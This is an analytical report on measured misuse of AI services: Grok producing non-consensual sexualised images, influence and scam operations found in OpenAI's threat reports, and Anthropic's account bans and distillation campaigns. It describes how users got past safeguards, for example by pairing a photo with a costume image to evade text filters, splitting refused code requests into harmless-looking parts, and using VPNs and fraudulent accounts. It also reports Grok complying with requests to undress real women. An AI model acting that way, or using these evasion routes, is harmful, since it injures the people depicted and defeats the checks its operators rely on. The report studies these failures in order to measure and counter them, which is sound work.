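Neither restriction covered Grok's app and website, where users could still make sexual images in private. After X announced the restrictions, nine Reuters reporters tested the chatbot (Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 2026). They uploaded photos of themselves in ordinary clothes and asked Grok to undress them or put them in provocative poses. In some requests, they said that the person pictured had not consented or that they wanted to humiliate that person (dev.ua's *Despite Mask's promises, Grok continues to create sexualized photos of people*).

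Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) between 14 and 16 January, and with 29 of 43 (67%) in a later round. With so few requests, the drop could easily be due to chance. Particle.news' *New Tests Find Musk’s Grok Still Generates Non‑Consensual Sexualized Images* reports that systems from OpenAI, Google and Meta refused comparable requests.

The tests are strong evidence of a missing safeguard, because the reporters did not have to disguise their requests. Consent is usually hard to judge from a photograph, but Grok often made the picture even when the reporters wrote that the woman had not agreed to be undressed. The tests don't measure how often users made such requests.

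Nobody has measured whether users moved from the public account to the app or website. That move would have had some benefit, because a picture that stays private doesn't humiliate the victim in front of strangers. But the user could still save it and post it on X or send it to the victim's classmates.

### What remained in February and March

The only large study of the restricted service comes from Delft University of Technology. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, Fontana and colleagues used ten accounts to check Grok's public replies at random times. They had first requested data from X under a European law that lets researchers do so, but X refused.

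They collected about 2.04 million conversations. Of these, 51,477 contained an image made by Grok, and the images were still available for 50,041. A language model that can read images flagged 2,643 of those as cases where a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person and Grok had complied. One researcher reviewed all 2,643, so that fewer people had to see the material, and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05% of the conversations with available images. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture. Without these, the share is 2.94%.

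This is much closer to a true misuse rate than the January figures, because the researchers examined both the request and the result, and had a denominator. It has two main weaknesses:

- Pictures had disappeared from 1,436 conversations, perhaps because X or the user had deleted them, and abusive pictures may be more likely to disappear. If every one of these conversations was abusive, the rate would be 5.8%.
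- The researchers checked the model's work on only 100 of the roughly 47,000 conversations that it had not flagged. If it had missed one abusive conversation in every 100 of these, the true rate would be about 4%.

The daily rate was mostly in the low single digits, with one peak slightly above 6%, and abuse continued throughout the five weeks. The block on revealing edits therefore reduced what Grok would do but did not stop the abuse.

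The requests suggest how users got past the restrictions. Only 5.2% of the confirmed cases involved swapping someone's clothes for swimwear, although "bikini" had been one of the most common words in the requests that Bouchaud collected. In far more cases, users asked for clothing to show more skin (60.4%) or for a sexualised outfit, such as a bunny suit (54.1%). Some users attached one picture of a woman and another of a costume and asked Grok to combine them. A filter that checks only the text would miss that request. Fontana and colleagues argue that safeguards have to cover the whole exchange, including the pictures and any earlier edits.

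About 81% of the people depicted appeared to be women. The researchers' software classed 22.7% as private individuals, but that share is very unreliable because the software identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time.

#### A few users made most of the images

The 1,526 cases came from 839 users, about 4.2% of everyone in the sample who had obtained an image. Most appeared only once, but the 170 repeat users accounted for 56.2% of the cases. The nine most active users accounted for 20.3%, about 34 cases each. Their real totals were probably higher, since the researchers saw only a sample of Grok's replies.

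If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case, it would have prevented 687 cases and left 839, a reduction of roughly 45%. This estimate assumes that X detected every first case immediately and that nobody came back with a new account, so the real reduction would have been smaller. Still, reviewing only the nine most active accounts could have prevented up to a fifth of the abuse in the sample.

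### Why 65% did not become 3%

The CCDH's 65% and the Delft study's 3% measure different things, so comparing them does not show that the restrictions eliminated 95% of the problem. The CCDH counted any picture that looked sexualised, whatever the user had typed. Fontana and colleagues counted a conversation only if a user had explicitly asked for a sexual image of a real person, Grok had made it, and a human reviewer agreed. A picture of an invented woman in a swimsuit could therefore count towards the 65% but not the 3%.

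The definition makes a large difference even within the Delft study. The language model's judgements alone would have given a rate of 5.3%, but the human reviewer rejected more than two fifths of them. Nobody knows what rate the same procedure would have found in early January, and the reduction would look much larger if that rate were 50% than if it were 20%.

The users had also changed. In early January, anyone with an X account could make pictures with the Grok account, and many people were copying a popular joke. By late February, the people making pictures this way were mostly subscribers, and the craze had passed. Fontana and colleagues say their data cannot show whether the abuse had increased or decreased since January.

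Even two comparable rates would not show how far the number of sexualised images fell. The Delft team capped its collection to avoid overloading X, so its 51,477 image conversations don't show how many images Grok produced in total.

A rough comparison suggests that image-making on Grok's public account fell a great deal. Bouchaud found that at least a quarter of the posts tagging Grok between 25 December and 1 January asked for an image. In the Delft sample, only 2.5% of conversations contained an image from Grok. The first figure counts requests and the second counts results, but that doesn't easily explain a tenfold gap unless Grok was refusing most requests, which was the purpose of the restrictions. The evidence does not show how much of the fall was due to the charge, the block or the end of the craze.

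### Whether X should have charged for the feature

The payment restriction angered many people who wanted X to stop the abuse. A spokesperson for the British prime minister called it "insulting" to victims and said X had turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, said it let X "profit from harm". The charity conceded that charging might slightly reduce the number of images and make users easier to trace, but said this was little comfort when so few cases of intimate image abuse end in a conviction.

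CIR viewed charging more favourably. It argued that subscribers are easier to identify, and that having to supply billing details makes it harder to open several accounts or return after a ban. It considered charging useful only alongside other safeguards, and noted that some services accept cryptocurrency, though even having to pay that way would deter casual users.

Henry Ajder, a deepfake researcher, told Nolan that people can easily give false details or use temporary payment methods, and that tracing someone helps only after the picture exists. Ashley St. Clair, a commentator and the mother of one of Musk's children, was among the victims. She said many of the accounts targeting her were already verified, so the charge would not have affected them.

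The two sides disagree more about what would count as success than about the facts. At ElevenLabs, a small charge probably deterred people who cloned voices for amusement more than people who expected to make money. Most people who joined the bikini craze resembled the first group, so $8 a month plausibly stopped many of them. Even if the charge worked, the objection that X should not earn money from such images still holds. X could have answered it by suspending the feature until the block was ready.

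The Delft results count against the claim that traceability deters the rest. If the payment restriction worked as X described it, X had billing details for nearly all of the 839 users, including the nine who made a fifth of the images. These users either did not expect X to act on those details or did not care. Traceability reduces misuse only if the company acts against the users it can identify, and there is no public record of how many of these accounts X closed.

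### What regulators have found

Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. By 3 February it had said the investigation could not include xAI, because the law limits its power to examine illegal images people make with standalone chatbots (MLex, *UK online safety probe into X’s Grok constrained by law, excludes xAI*, 2026). The investigation therefore covers the public account X had restricted, but not the app and website it had left open.

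Ofcom tested Grok on X in February and March, using accounts and devices it controlled, according to Digital Policy Alert's timeline. The tests overlapped with the Delft study, so their results could help confirm or correct the study's 3% figure. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), last updated on 14 October, does not include the results.

In that update, Ofcom said it would concentrate on X's duties to protect people from illegal content. The only shortcoming the update described was that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. X had since corrected this, and it was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom had not decided whether X broke the law over the Grok images. If it finds that X did, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

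The European Commission's investigation was also unfinished when Vergnolle wrote about it on 3 December 2026, the week a new EU ban on AI undressing tools took effect. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed another law when it had not yet enforced the existing one. He wants the Commission to rule that platforms can't leave an integrated service such as Grok out of their risk reports.

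## ChatGPT: everyday uses and OpenAI's reports of abuse

Researchers could count Grok's pictures because Grok posted them publicly. People use ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, in private, so most of what outsiders know about its misuse comes from OpenAI. OpenAI's researchers have studied what ordinary users ask for, and since February 2024 the company has published threat reports about abusers it has banned. Neither source gives a misuse rate, but comparing them shows whether abusers ask for different things than ordinary users do.

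OpenAI's stated purpose is too broad to compare usefully with misuse. Its threat report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) says the company builds tools "that help people solve really hard problems". That description covers nearly any misuse, including a Chinese-speaking scammer's attempt to charm a stranger in Indonesian. Measured use is a better standard because it shows which tasks OpenAI sees every day.

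### What most people ask for

For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and their co-authors (2025) took a random sample of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025, removed identifying details, and had language models sort the messages by topic. Entrepreneur's *Here's How People Are Actually Using ChatGPT, According to OpenAI* describes the data as more than 1.5 million messages from 130,000 users, possibly because the researchers drew more than one sample.

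Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up 78% of messages. According to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, practical guidance accounted for around 29%, including tutoring at about 10%. Seeking information grew from 14% to 24% over the period, while writing declined from 36%. If the three topics still totalled 78% at the end, writing had fallen to about a quarter. Programming made up a relatively small share.

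The share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to more than 70% a year later. Writing was the most common task among the messages about work.

The study covered only the consumer plans (eDiscovery Today, *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT*, 2025). It left out business accounts and developers who connect their own software to OpenAI's models, so programming is probably more common across all OpenAI services than in these figures. The data are also about a year and a half old. The main limitation for studying misuse is that a conversation's topic doesn't reveal its purpose, since a cover letter and a fraudulent email both count as writing.

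### What banned users asked for

OpenAI's early threat reports were mostly about propaganda and hacking. The May 2024 report covered five influence operations, two from Russia and one each from China, Iran and a commercial company in Israel, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds actors from Russia, China, Iran, and Israel*. By October 2025, OpenAI had reported on more than 40 networks.

Five reports published between October 2025 and October 2026 describe 19 cases. Eleven were covert influence campaigns, three were scams and three were hacking operations. One of the other two involved users apparently linked to the Chinese government who wanted help with surveillance and profiling, and the other looked like an attempt to recruit American officials. A case is usually one group of accounts, but the October 2025 scam case covers networks in several countries.

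The table shows how many cases involved each task. Most cases involved several tasks, and the counts are minimums because OpenAI does not list every request.

| Task | Influence (11) | Scams (3) | Hacking (3) | Other (2) | All (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing for targets or the public | 9 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 16 |
| Internal paperwork, such as status reports | 7 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Code or technical help | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
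| Images or video | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Translation | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Research | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |

Writing is the most common use in OpenAI's abuse reports, as it is in ordinary work use. Seven of the 19 cases are counted as translation. In six more, people wrote their requests in Chinese, Russian or Persian and asked for text in another language, so abusers used ChatGPT to work across languages in 13 cases.

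Scammers also used ChatGPT for a surprising amount of office work. A scam centre, probably in Myanmar, used it to organise schedules, draft announcements and allocate desks and dormitory places. OpenAI's February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, describes a Cambodian romance scam whose workers had ChatGPT write daily reports on their victims, including an estimate of how much money they could still take from each. One worker also asked for tax advice, giving "scammer" as their occupation.

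Hackers mostly asked for code, usually ordinary components or help with debugging. This fits earlier cases. OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024) describes suspected Chinese hackers who used the company's models for research, code and deceptive emails. OpenAI's *Operation “ScopeCreep”* (2025) describes a Russian-speaking group that used the models to debug malware.

Abusers mostly perform everyday tasks for forbidden purposes, so knowing the task alone barely helps to identify them. Suppose that one user in 10,000 is an abuser, and that 84% of abusers (16 of 19) and 60% of other users ask for help with writing. About 1.4 in 10,000 of the users who ask for such help would then be abusers, hardly more than among all users. The 60% and the one in 10,000 are invented, but no plausible figures would make such a common task a useful warning sign.

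OpenAI reached a similar conclusion from its own investigations. In October 2025 it wrote that a "meaningful share" of threat activity involved requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context. It therefore looks for patterns in an account's behaviour instead of judging single requests.

Nearly all the cases fail the purpose test, since OpenAI does not promote ChatGPT for fraud or covert propaganda. The closest to an exception is "Stop News", a campaign that praised Russia's role in Africa and seems to have been the work of a marketing company. The same accounts also produced advertisements for Russian businesses. A marketing firm that wants copy in bulk is an ordinary customer, and the campaign differed from the advertisements only in its hidden sponsor and fake news outlets.

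OpenAI's policies prohibit fraud and scams, and the company says that all of the more than 40 networks it had reported by October 2025 broke its usage policies.

### Refusals and blocked countries

OpenAI relies on technical blocks as well as bans. It says its models "consistently refused outright malicious requests" in the 2025 hacking cases. The hackers responded by asking for harmless-looking pieces of code, which they probably assembled elsewhere. OpenAI found no evidence that its models had given them new capabilities. OpenAI was assessing its own product and did not say how many requests the models had refused or accepted, though its judgement may well be right. Its newer models are also much more capable.

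OpenAI also blocks access from Russia, China and North Korea. In at least six of the 19 cases, people got around restrictions of this kind or hid their location with a VPN. The block is easy to evade, but the cases can't show how many people it stopped, because anyone it stopped had no account to ban. Users also have to do much less to pass a location check than to pass the identity checks that OpenAI now requires for some cyber capabilities.

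### The two campaigns of October 2026

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one Russian and one Iranian. It named the Russian campaign "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines". The table draws on two reports of the findings, Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

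| | Russian campaign | Iranian campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Ukraine's reputation in Latin America, and politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia | The conflict between the United States and Iran |
| What ChatGPT did | Wrote reports to superiors, and some fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings | Improved long articles, and wrote pitches to editors, internal reports and batches of comments |
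| What people did by other means | Ran a fake research centre with real local staff | Posed as seven invented journalists and placed the articles |
| Reach | Press coverage, fact-checks and official denials | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets; comments drew little response |
| OpenAI's rating (1 to 6) | 5 | 4 for the articles, 2 for the comments |

The rating is OpenAI's judgement on the Breakout Scale, which measures how far an influence campaign spreads. A Category 1 campaign stays on one platform, and a Category 4 campaign reaches mainstream media. OpenAI had never before rated a campaign it disrupted as Category 5.

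#### The Russian research centre

The Russians mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. Huo (2026) describes this in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* as updating their bosses. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use it to create campaign material. Lautman (2026) reports in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that they also used it to translate and edit.

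People did most of the visible work. The operators used an invented person called Mia Clark to control a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. They recruited local researchers, who seem not to have known that they were working for Russians. Antoniuk reports that much of what the centre published was these employees' own research.

The best-documented deception took place in Peru. The operators claimed that in May 2026 they had used a fake email address to pose as Lima's regional education authority. They told schools to hold events about Ukraine that mentioned Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist especially controversial in Poland. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some with a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament.

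The stories are better evidence than the operators' reports to their superiors, in which they also took credit for events they had nothing to do with. OpenAI warns against accepting the operators' claims at face value. They had a reason to exaggerate to their superiors, and their reports are OpenAI's main source of information about the campaign.

#### The Iranian journalists

The Iranian operators relied more on ChatGPT for what the public saw. They used it to refine long articles in English and to write to editors under the seven false names. The articles OpenAI found date from July 2025 to October 2026, so the campaign ran for about 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans.

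Fewer editors were deceived than the number of articles suggests. The count includes republished pieces, and one of the invented journalists posted in the community section of Daily Kos, an American political site whose staff do not review such posts. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, but nobody has reported how many people read the articles.

OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. Darren Linvill, who studies disinformation at Clemson University, attributed more of the Iranian campaign's success to ChatGPT. Bot Mutiny reports that he told NPR it had helped the operators write English authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. The two views are compatible, because the Russians could have written to their bosses without AI, but seven Persian-speaking "journalists"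 might not have persuaded many English-language editors to publish them without help.

### How far campaigns spread

ChatGPT's share of a campaign's writing is a poor predictor of the campaign's reach. The Russian campaign received the highest rating, although it used ChatGPT mainly for paperwork. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese campaigns that used ChatGPT mainly for comments and cartoons. Most of their posts drew little or no response, and OpenAI put both campaigns in Category 1.

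A user in a group of Russian accounts had ChatGPT write seven short posts in a single request, and OpenAI found six of them on X under different accounts. The most popular post had more than 150,000 views and came from an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. The wording also differed, and six posts is a small sample, but the gap in views is far too large for wording to be the likely explanation.

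OpenAI's investigators had made the same point two years earlier. According to Michigan Public (2024), OpenAI's Ben Nimmo said after the May 2024 report that AI let propagandists write more and translate better but did not solve their main problem, which was getting the material to people in a credible way. Many later campaigns tried to solve it by inventing respectable institutions. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank whose website displayed the names of famous scholars. Of the 36 articles OpenAI checked on the site, 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. The campaign used ChatGPT to write social media posts promoting the institute, and its immediate reach was small.

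These findings suggest that a ban does the most damage to campaigns that have little besides text. A campaign that also has a research centre, staff and press contacts loses only a convenient editing tool.

### Why the cases give no rate

OpenAI chooses which cases to publish. It says its October 2025 section on China is based on "a selection" of its disruptions and gives a limited snapshot. Eleven of the 19 recent cases are influence campaigns, but that share doesn't show whether people use ChatGPT more often for propaganda than for fraud. Scams may be far more numerous but less interesting to write about individually.

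OpenAI's own interests may also affect which cases it reports. It devoted its whole June 2026 report to the two Chinese campaigns in Category 1. One blamed AI data centres for rising electricity prices, and the other had links to accounts that spread false claims about a leak of ChatGPT users' data. OpenAI would probably have left both out if it had chosen cases by their harm to the public, but it argues that they matter for what they reveal about China's intentions.

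Detection also biases the published cases, which probably overrepresent careless users and those whom other investigators had already found. OpenAI began one investigation after a tip from Meta, and some of its hacking cases overlapped with what security companies had already published. One scam network happened to text an OpenAI investigator. A user who gives "scammer" as an occupation would be much easier to notice than one whose account has no known connections and who asks only for translations.

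Outside evidence confirms some individual cases but doesn't help estimate how many others OpenAI missed. For example, the FBI warned the public about a scam in which criminals posed as lawyers who could recover stolen money, and OpenAI later found accounts producing letters and fake bar association cards for the scam.

OpenAI also counts networks in these reports without giving the number of accounts in them, and a network could be one person or many employees. Anthropic, by contrast, publishes how many Claude accounts it bans in total.

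OpenAI's closest figure to a rate of misuse is an estimate about scams. In October 2025, it said that people used ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, and up to three times as often as scammers used it for scams. If "millions" meant 3 million, scammers used it at least 1 million times a month. ChatGPT received 2.5 billion messages a day, or about 75 billion a month, so scammers' uses would account for roughly one message in 75,000 if each use were a single message.

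A misuse rate that low would still mean a million attempts to deceive someone every month. This calculation is very rough because OpenAI did not define a "use" or explain how it counted scams it failed to detect, and a conversation with one victim can take hundreds of messages. The comparison with scam-spotting is an encouraging sign about ChatGPT's overall effect, but it counts a person who checks a suspicious text message the same as a criminal who writes to a thousand people.

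### Operators who returned or switched tools

Several groups remained active after OpenAI banned their accounts. OpenAI first reported on one of them, "Stop News", in October 2024. By 2025 its operators were back with new accounts, writing for websites that posed as the same African and British news outlets. They used ChatGPT to create far fewer images than before and to write more scripts for short videos. They seem to have made some of these videos with other companies' tools.

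The returning campaign had a small audience. Its main account on X had 172 followers in August 2025, and its most popular TikTok video had about 63,000 views. The ban may not be the reason, because the original campaign had probably reached fewer people than OpenAI first thought. OpenAI had based its earlier rating largely on the campaign's partnerships with British websites. The French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers later found that these partnerships were probably fictional, and that the operators had exploited flaws in the sites to add their own material.

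Another group moved to a competitor. In 2024, OpenAI banned the people behind an influence campaign it called "A2Z". The following year, Anthropic exposed a campaign on its own service, and OpenAI linked it to the same group. OpenAI could make the connection only because Anthropic had published details.

Many abusers also use several models at once, without waiting for a ban. One Russian user asked ChatGPT for prompts to give to Google's Gemini, and Chinese-speaking hackers asked it how to automate more of their work with DeepSeek, a Chinese model. According to OpenAI, scam centres very often change their behaviour slightly after a ban and start again, and some have begun telling ChatGPT to leave out long dashes, which many readers take as a sign of AI writing.

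The February 2026 report has the clearest example of a refusal that failed to stop a campaign. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation, which covered five of the six themes in the original plan. The user had evidently carried on without ChatGPT's advice, and needed little of it because they had supplied the outline themselves.

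OpenAI found online posts that matched the progress report, and almost nobody had seen them. It probably found only part of the activity, because the user claimed that social media companies had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. If that is true, the removals may have limited the operation's reach more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

The same user described a wider programme with hundreds of staff that ran Chinese open-weight models, including DeepSeek and Qwen, on its own equipment. OpenAI learned of the programme only because one member used ChatGPT for paperwork. OpenAI says posts written with ChatGPT similarly led investigators to the whole Burke Institute campaign. Bans therefore have a drawback as well as a benefit, because OpenAI can no longer see an abuser who moves to a private model. None of these reports gives figures for how many banned networks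 returned, moved elsewhere or gave up.

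## Claude: account bans and identity checks

Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic supplements its threat reports with totals. Every six months it publishes the number of accounts it has banned from Claude, appeals, and reports it has made about child sexual abuse. Bans rose almost eightfold in the first half of 2026, and in April Anthropic began asking some users for identity documents. These figures should show whether misuse is rising or a control is working, if any company's own figures can.

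### Coding tools and what abusers built

Anthropic promotes Claude particularly for programming and for "agentic" work, in which a model carries out a long task with little supervision. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) names agentic reasoning, tool use and coding as Claude's most distinctive capabilities. The company sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and has released add-ons to it for financial firms and insurers.

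Several cases in Anthropic's latest threat report, published in September 2026, required coding, the skill that Anthropic advertises. They include a network of fake dating apps for defrauding users and surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. Coding is a narrower stated use than OpenAI's "really hard problems", so it predicts somewhat better which tasks abusers will want done. It predicts propaganda less well, although some of the propagandists also used Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. All of these cases fail the purpose test.

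Stated use and misuse match even more closely in agentic work. Anthropic argues that AI adds more risk by helping hackers through every stage of an attack, faster and with fewer resources, than by finding new ways into software. The company also offers its ordinary customers AI that can carry out long tasks with little supervision.

The threat report is a poor guide to which abuses are common. It has about 40 pages on influence operations, 37 on cyber operations and 30 on surveillance, but 4 on scams and fraud. Yet fraud dominates the recent malicious incidents in the AI Incident Database. Anthropic warns that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose them because they were notable or new.

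Anthropic's rules already covered most of this. The *Usage Policy* (2026) applies to everyone who submits anything to Claude, including people who use it through another company's product. It prohibits some uses for all users, sets extra requirements for uses that could harm individuals, and gives guidelines for cases such as products for minors. The earlier *Usage policy update* (2025) added material on cybersecurity and agentic use, effective from September 2025.

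The current version of Anthropic's usage policy took effect on 12 November 2026. According to Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026), it draws on misuse the company saw over the past year. A new section on deceptive campaigns gathers rules previously scattered across the policy, so Anthropic passes the rule test for influence operations. Anthropic also specified that nobody may use Claude to build guidance and control software for weapons, as Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) notes. That wording came after the weapons cases in the threat report, so it doesn't show that Anthropic foresaw them, though a broader rule may already have covered them.

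### Four half-years of bans

Anthropic's enforcement figures come from four editions of its transparency page, covering late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), early 2025 (Anthropic, 2025), late 2025 (Anthropic, 2026) and early 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Appeals that succeeded | Child-safety reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 421 |
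| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 613 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 5,005 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 15,079 |

Bans fell by 37% in early 2025, then doubled and later rose 7.9-fold. The early fall is as hard to interpret as the later rise. It could mean that fewer people misused Claude, that Anthropic caught fewer of those who did, or that someone had created an unusual number of fake accounts in late 2024.

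On its transparency page, Anthropic gives no reason for the latest increase, and it does not seem to have explained it elsewhere. It also doesn't divide the bans by type of violation, so the 11.4 million could include bans on fraudsters, teenagers and people who signed up from unsupported countries.

The overview of Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) explains how the company detects violations but gives neither the number of bans nor the reasons for them. The report covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the European law, and its period, May to December 2025, ends just before the eightfold rise.

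### What could multiply bans by eight

The number of correct bans equals the number of accounts, times the share misusing the service, times the share of abusers detected. Correct bans could therefore rise 7.9 times without a dramatic change in any one of these, since doubling all three would increase them eightfold.

**More users.** For growth alone to explain the rise, Claude would have needed about eight times as many accounts as six months earlier. Anthropic doesn't publish its number of accounts. The nearest official figure is in its *Designated point of contact for users in the EU*, which puts average monthly EU users in the six months to October 2025 "well below" 45 million, the threshold above which stricter European rules apply. This upper limit covers only one region and predates the rise, so it is little help.

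**Better detection** could explain some of the rise in bans. Anthropic monitors conversations with classifiers, which are versions of Claude that it has instructed or trained to recognise particular violations. In February 2026 it said it had also built tools for spotting coordinated activity across large numbers of accounts. With such tools, one discovery could lead to thousands of bans. But if Anthropic was already catching more than about 13% of abusive accounts in late 2025, better detection alone could not have produced the whole rise, because the share detected can't exceed 100%.

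**Mass-created accounts.** Some companies resell access to Claude through large pools of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found one network that managed more than 20,000 at once, and says that new accounts replace those it bans. As an illustration, if Anthropic banned every account in a network of 20,000 once a week and the operator replaced them all, that network would produce 520,000 bans in six months. Nineteen such networks would account for the whole increase of about 10 million.

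The number of appeals suggests that this is not the whole explanation. An operator with 20,000 disposable accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. If such operators had caused the entire increase and never appealed, appeals should have stayed near 52,000. Instead they rose to 398,000, and the appeal rate stayed at about 3.5% of banned accounts. Many of the newly banned accounts therefore probably belonged to individuals who wanted them back.

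In its figures for early 2025, Anthropic listed only violations of its usage policy as grounds for action. From the next edition, it also listed violations of its terms of service and its rules on supported regions. This change came one period too early to explain the eightfold rise, and Anthropic may have counted bans on these grounds all along. It could still have enforced the region rules much more strictly in 2026 without changing the wording.

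People may have abused Claude more. The threat report shows that serious abusers were active throughout the period, but it doesn't give the number of accounts or a rate.

The most plausible explanation for the rise in bans is a combination of growth in use, mass-created accounts, better tools for finding those accounts, and stricter enforcement against ordinary users. But the published totals are equally consistent with a large rise in misuse. To settle the question, Anthropic would have to publish bans by reason and the number of active accounts, both of which it must have.

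### Appeals and mistaken bans

The number of bans Anthropic overturned rose 25-fold, three times as fast as the number of bans. About one appeal in nine succeeded, compared with one in 30 in the previous half-year. Anthropic may have made more mistakes or reviewed appeals more generously. A reviewer can also overturn a correct ban to give someone a second chance.

If the 42,000 overturned bans were the only mistakes, 0.4% of bans were wrong. If the 10.6% rate applied to everyone who was banned, about 1.2 million bans were wrong. The true number is probably between the two. It is probably lower than 1.2 million because people who think a ban is unfair are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules, and higher than 42,000 because some wrongly banned users never appeal and reviewers can reject a good appeal.

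An 11% success rate for appeals is fairly low for online platforms. Agence Europe reports European Commission figures showing that platforms overturned 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested over two years. The comparison is loose because most of those platforms decide about posts as well as accounts. A low rate could also mean either that the bans were accurate or that reviewers were reluctant to reverse them.

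### Child-safety reports

Anthropic sends reports of child sexual abuse material to NCMEC, the American centre that collects such reports for the police. Most of these reports are about images users upload to Claude. Software compares the hash, or digital fingerprint, of each uploaded image with the hashes of known abuse images.

These reports multiplied by eight in late 2025, half a year before bans did. Anthropic had just added classifiers that can recognise images nobody has catalogued, but the breakdown for early 2026 suggests that they explain only a small part of the increase. Of 15,079 reports, 12,614 came from hash matches and 2,018 from the classifier for new material. Another 193 concerned matters such as grooming or trafficking. The three categories add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. If the classifier also found about 13% of the material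 in late 2025, hash matches would still have risen about sevenfold.

More people may have uploaded such images, Anthropic may have scanned more uploads, or the lists of known images may have grown. The rise from 5,005 to 15,079 is harder to interpret because Anthropic counted "pieces of content" until the end of 2025 and "reports" afterwards, and one report can include several images.

Even so, these figures are better than the ban totals because they cover one kind of misuse, and the latest edition separates them by detection method. Outsiders can at least test an explanation against them, which they can't do with ban totals that Anthropic doesn't break down.

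### What the region rules stopped

Anthropic does not offer Claude in some countries, including Russia and China. It tightened the rule in Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), because companies from those countries had still been getting access. As Meduza summarises the current rules, three groups may not use Claude:

- people who are physically in an unsupported region
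- companies registered there, and their employees anywhere in the world
- companies elsewhere in which people or organisations from such a region hold a controlling stake

These rules depend on where users are, regardless of what they use Claude for, so bans under them provide no evidence about misuse. For example, a teacher in Moscow who asks Claude for a lesson plan breaks them.

The rules have failed on a large scale. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice known as distillation.

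| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it wanted from Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies to sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | More than 3.4 million | Agentic work, coding, data analysis, computer vision |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Agentic coding and tool use |

Moonshot and MiniMax wanted almost the same capabilities that Anthropic advertises. When a developer advertises its best capabilities, competitors also learn which ones are worth copying.

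Whether distillation counts as misuse is debatable. Anthropic calls it a widely used and legitimate training method when a lab applies it to its own models, and banning competitors from distilling Claude protects Anthropic's business. But the operators deceived Anthropic to get access. Anthropic also argues that copied models are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards and so could help people make biological weapons or attack computer systems, though it gives no example of this happening.

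Anthropic responded by tightening checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that had most often let fraudulent accounts in. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*, Anthropic attributed a later, larger campaign to Alibaba, with more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. These came from just over 3,500 accounts that Anthropic called fraudulent, an average of about 43,000 exchanges per account, compared with about 670 in the three earlier campaigns.

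The number of bans is therefore a poor measure of the scale of abuse. If Anthropic had banned all 3,500 accounts in the first half of 2026, they would have made up 0.03% of its bans. Yet they carried out more than nine times as many exchanges as the 24,000 accounts in the earlier campaigns.

Individuals were also able to pay. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes a wave of bans that users in Russia began reporting on 1 October 2026. One of them had paid $200 a month for more than a year, so Anthropic had accepted at least $2,400 from someone its rules excluded.

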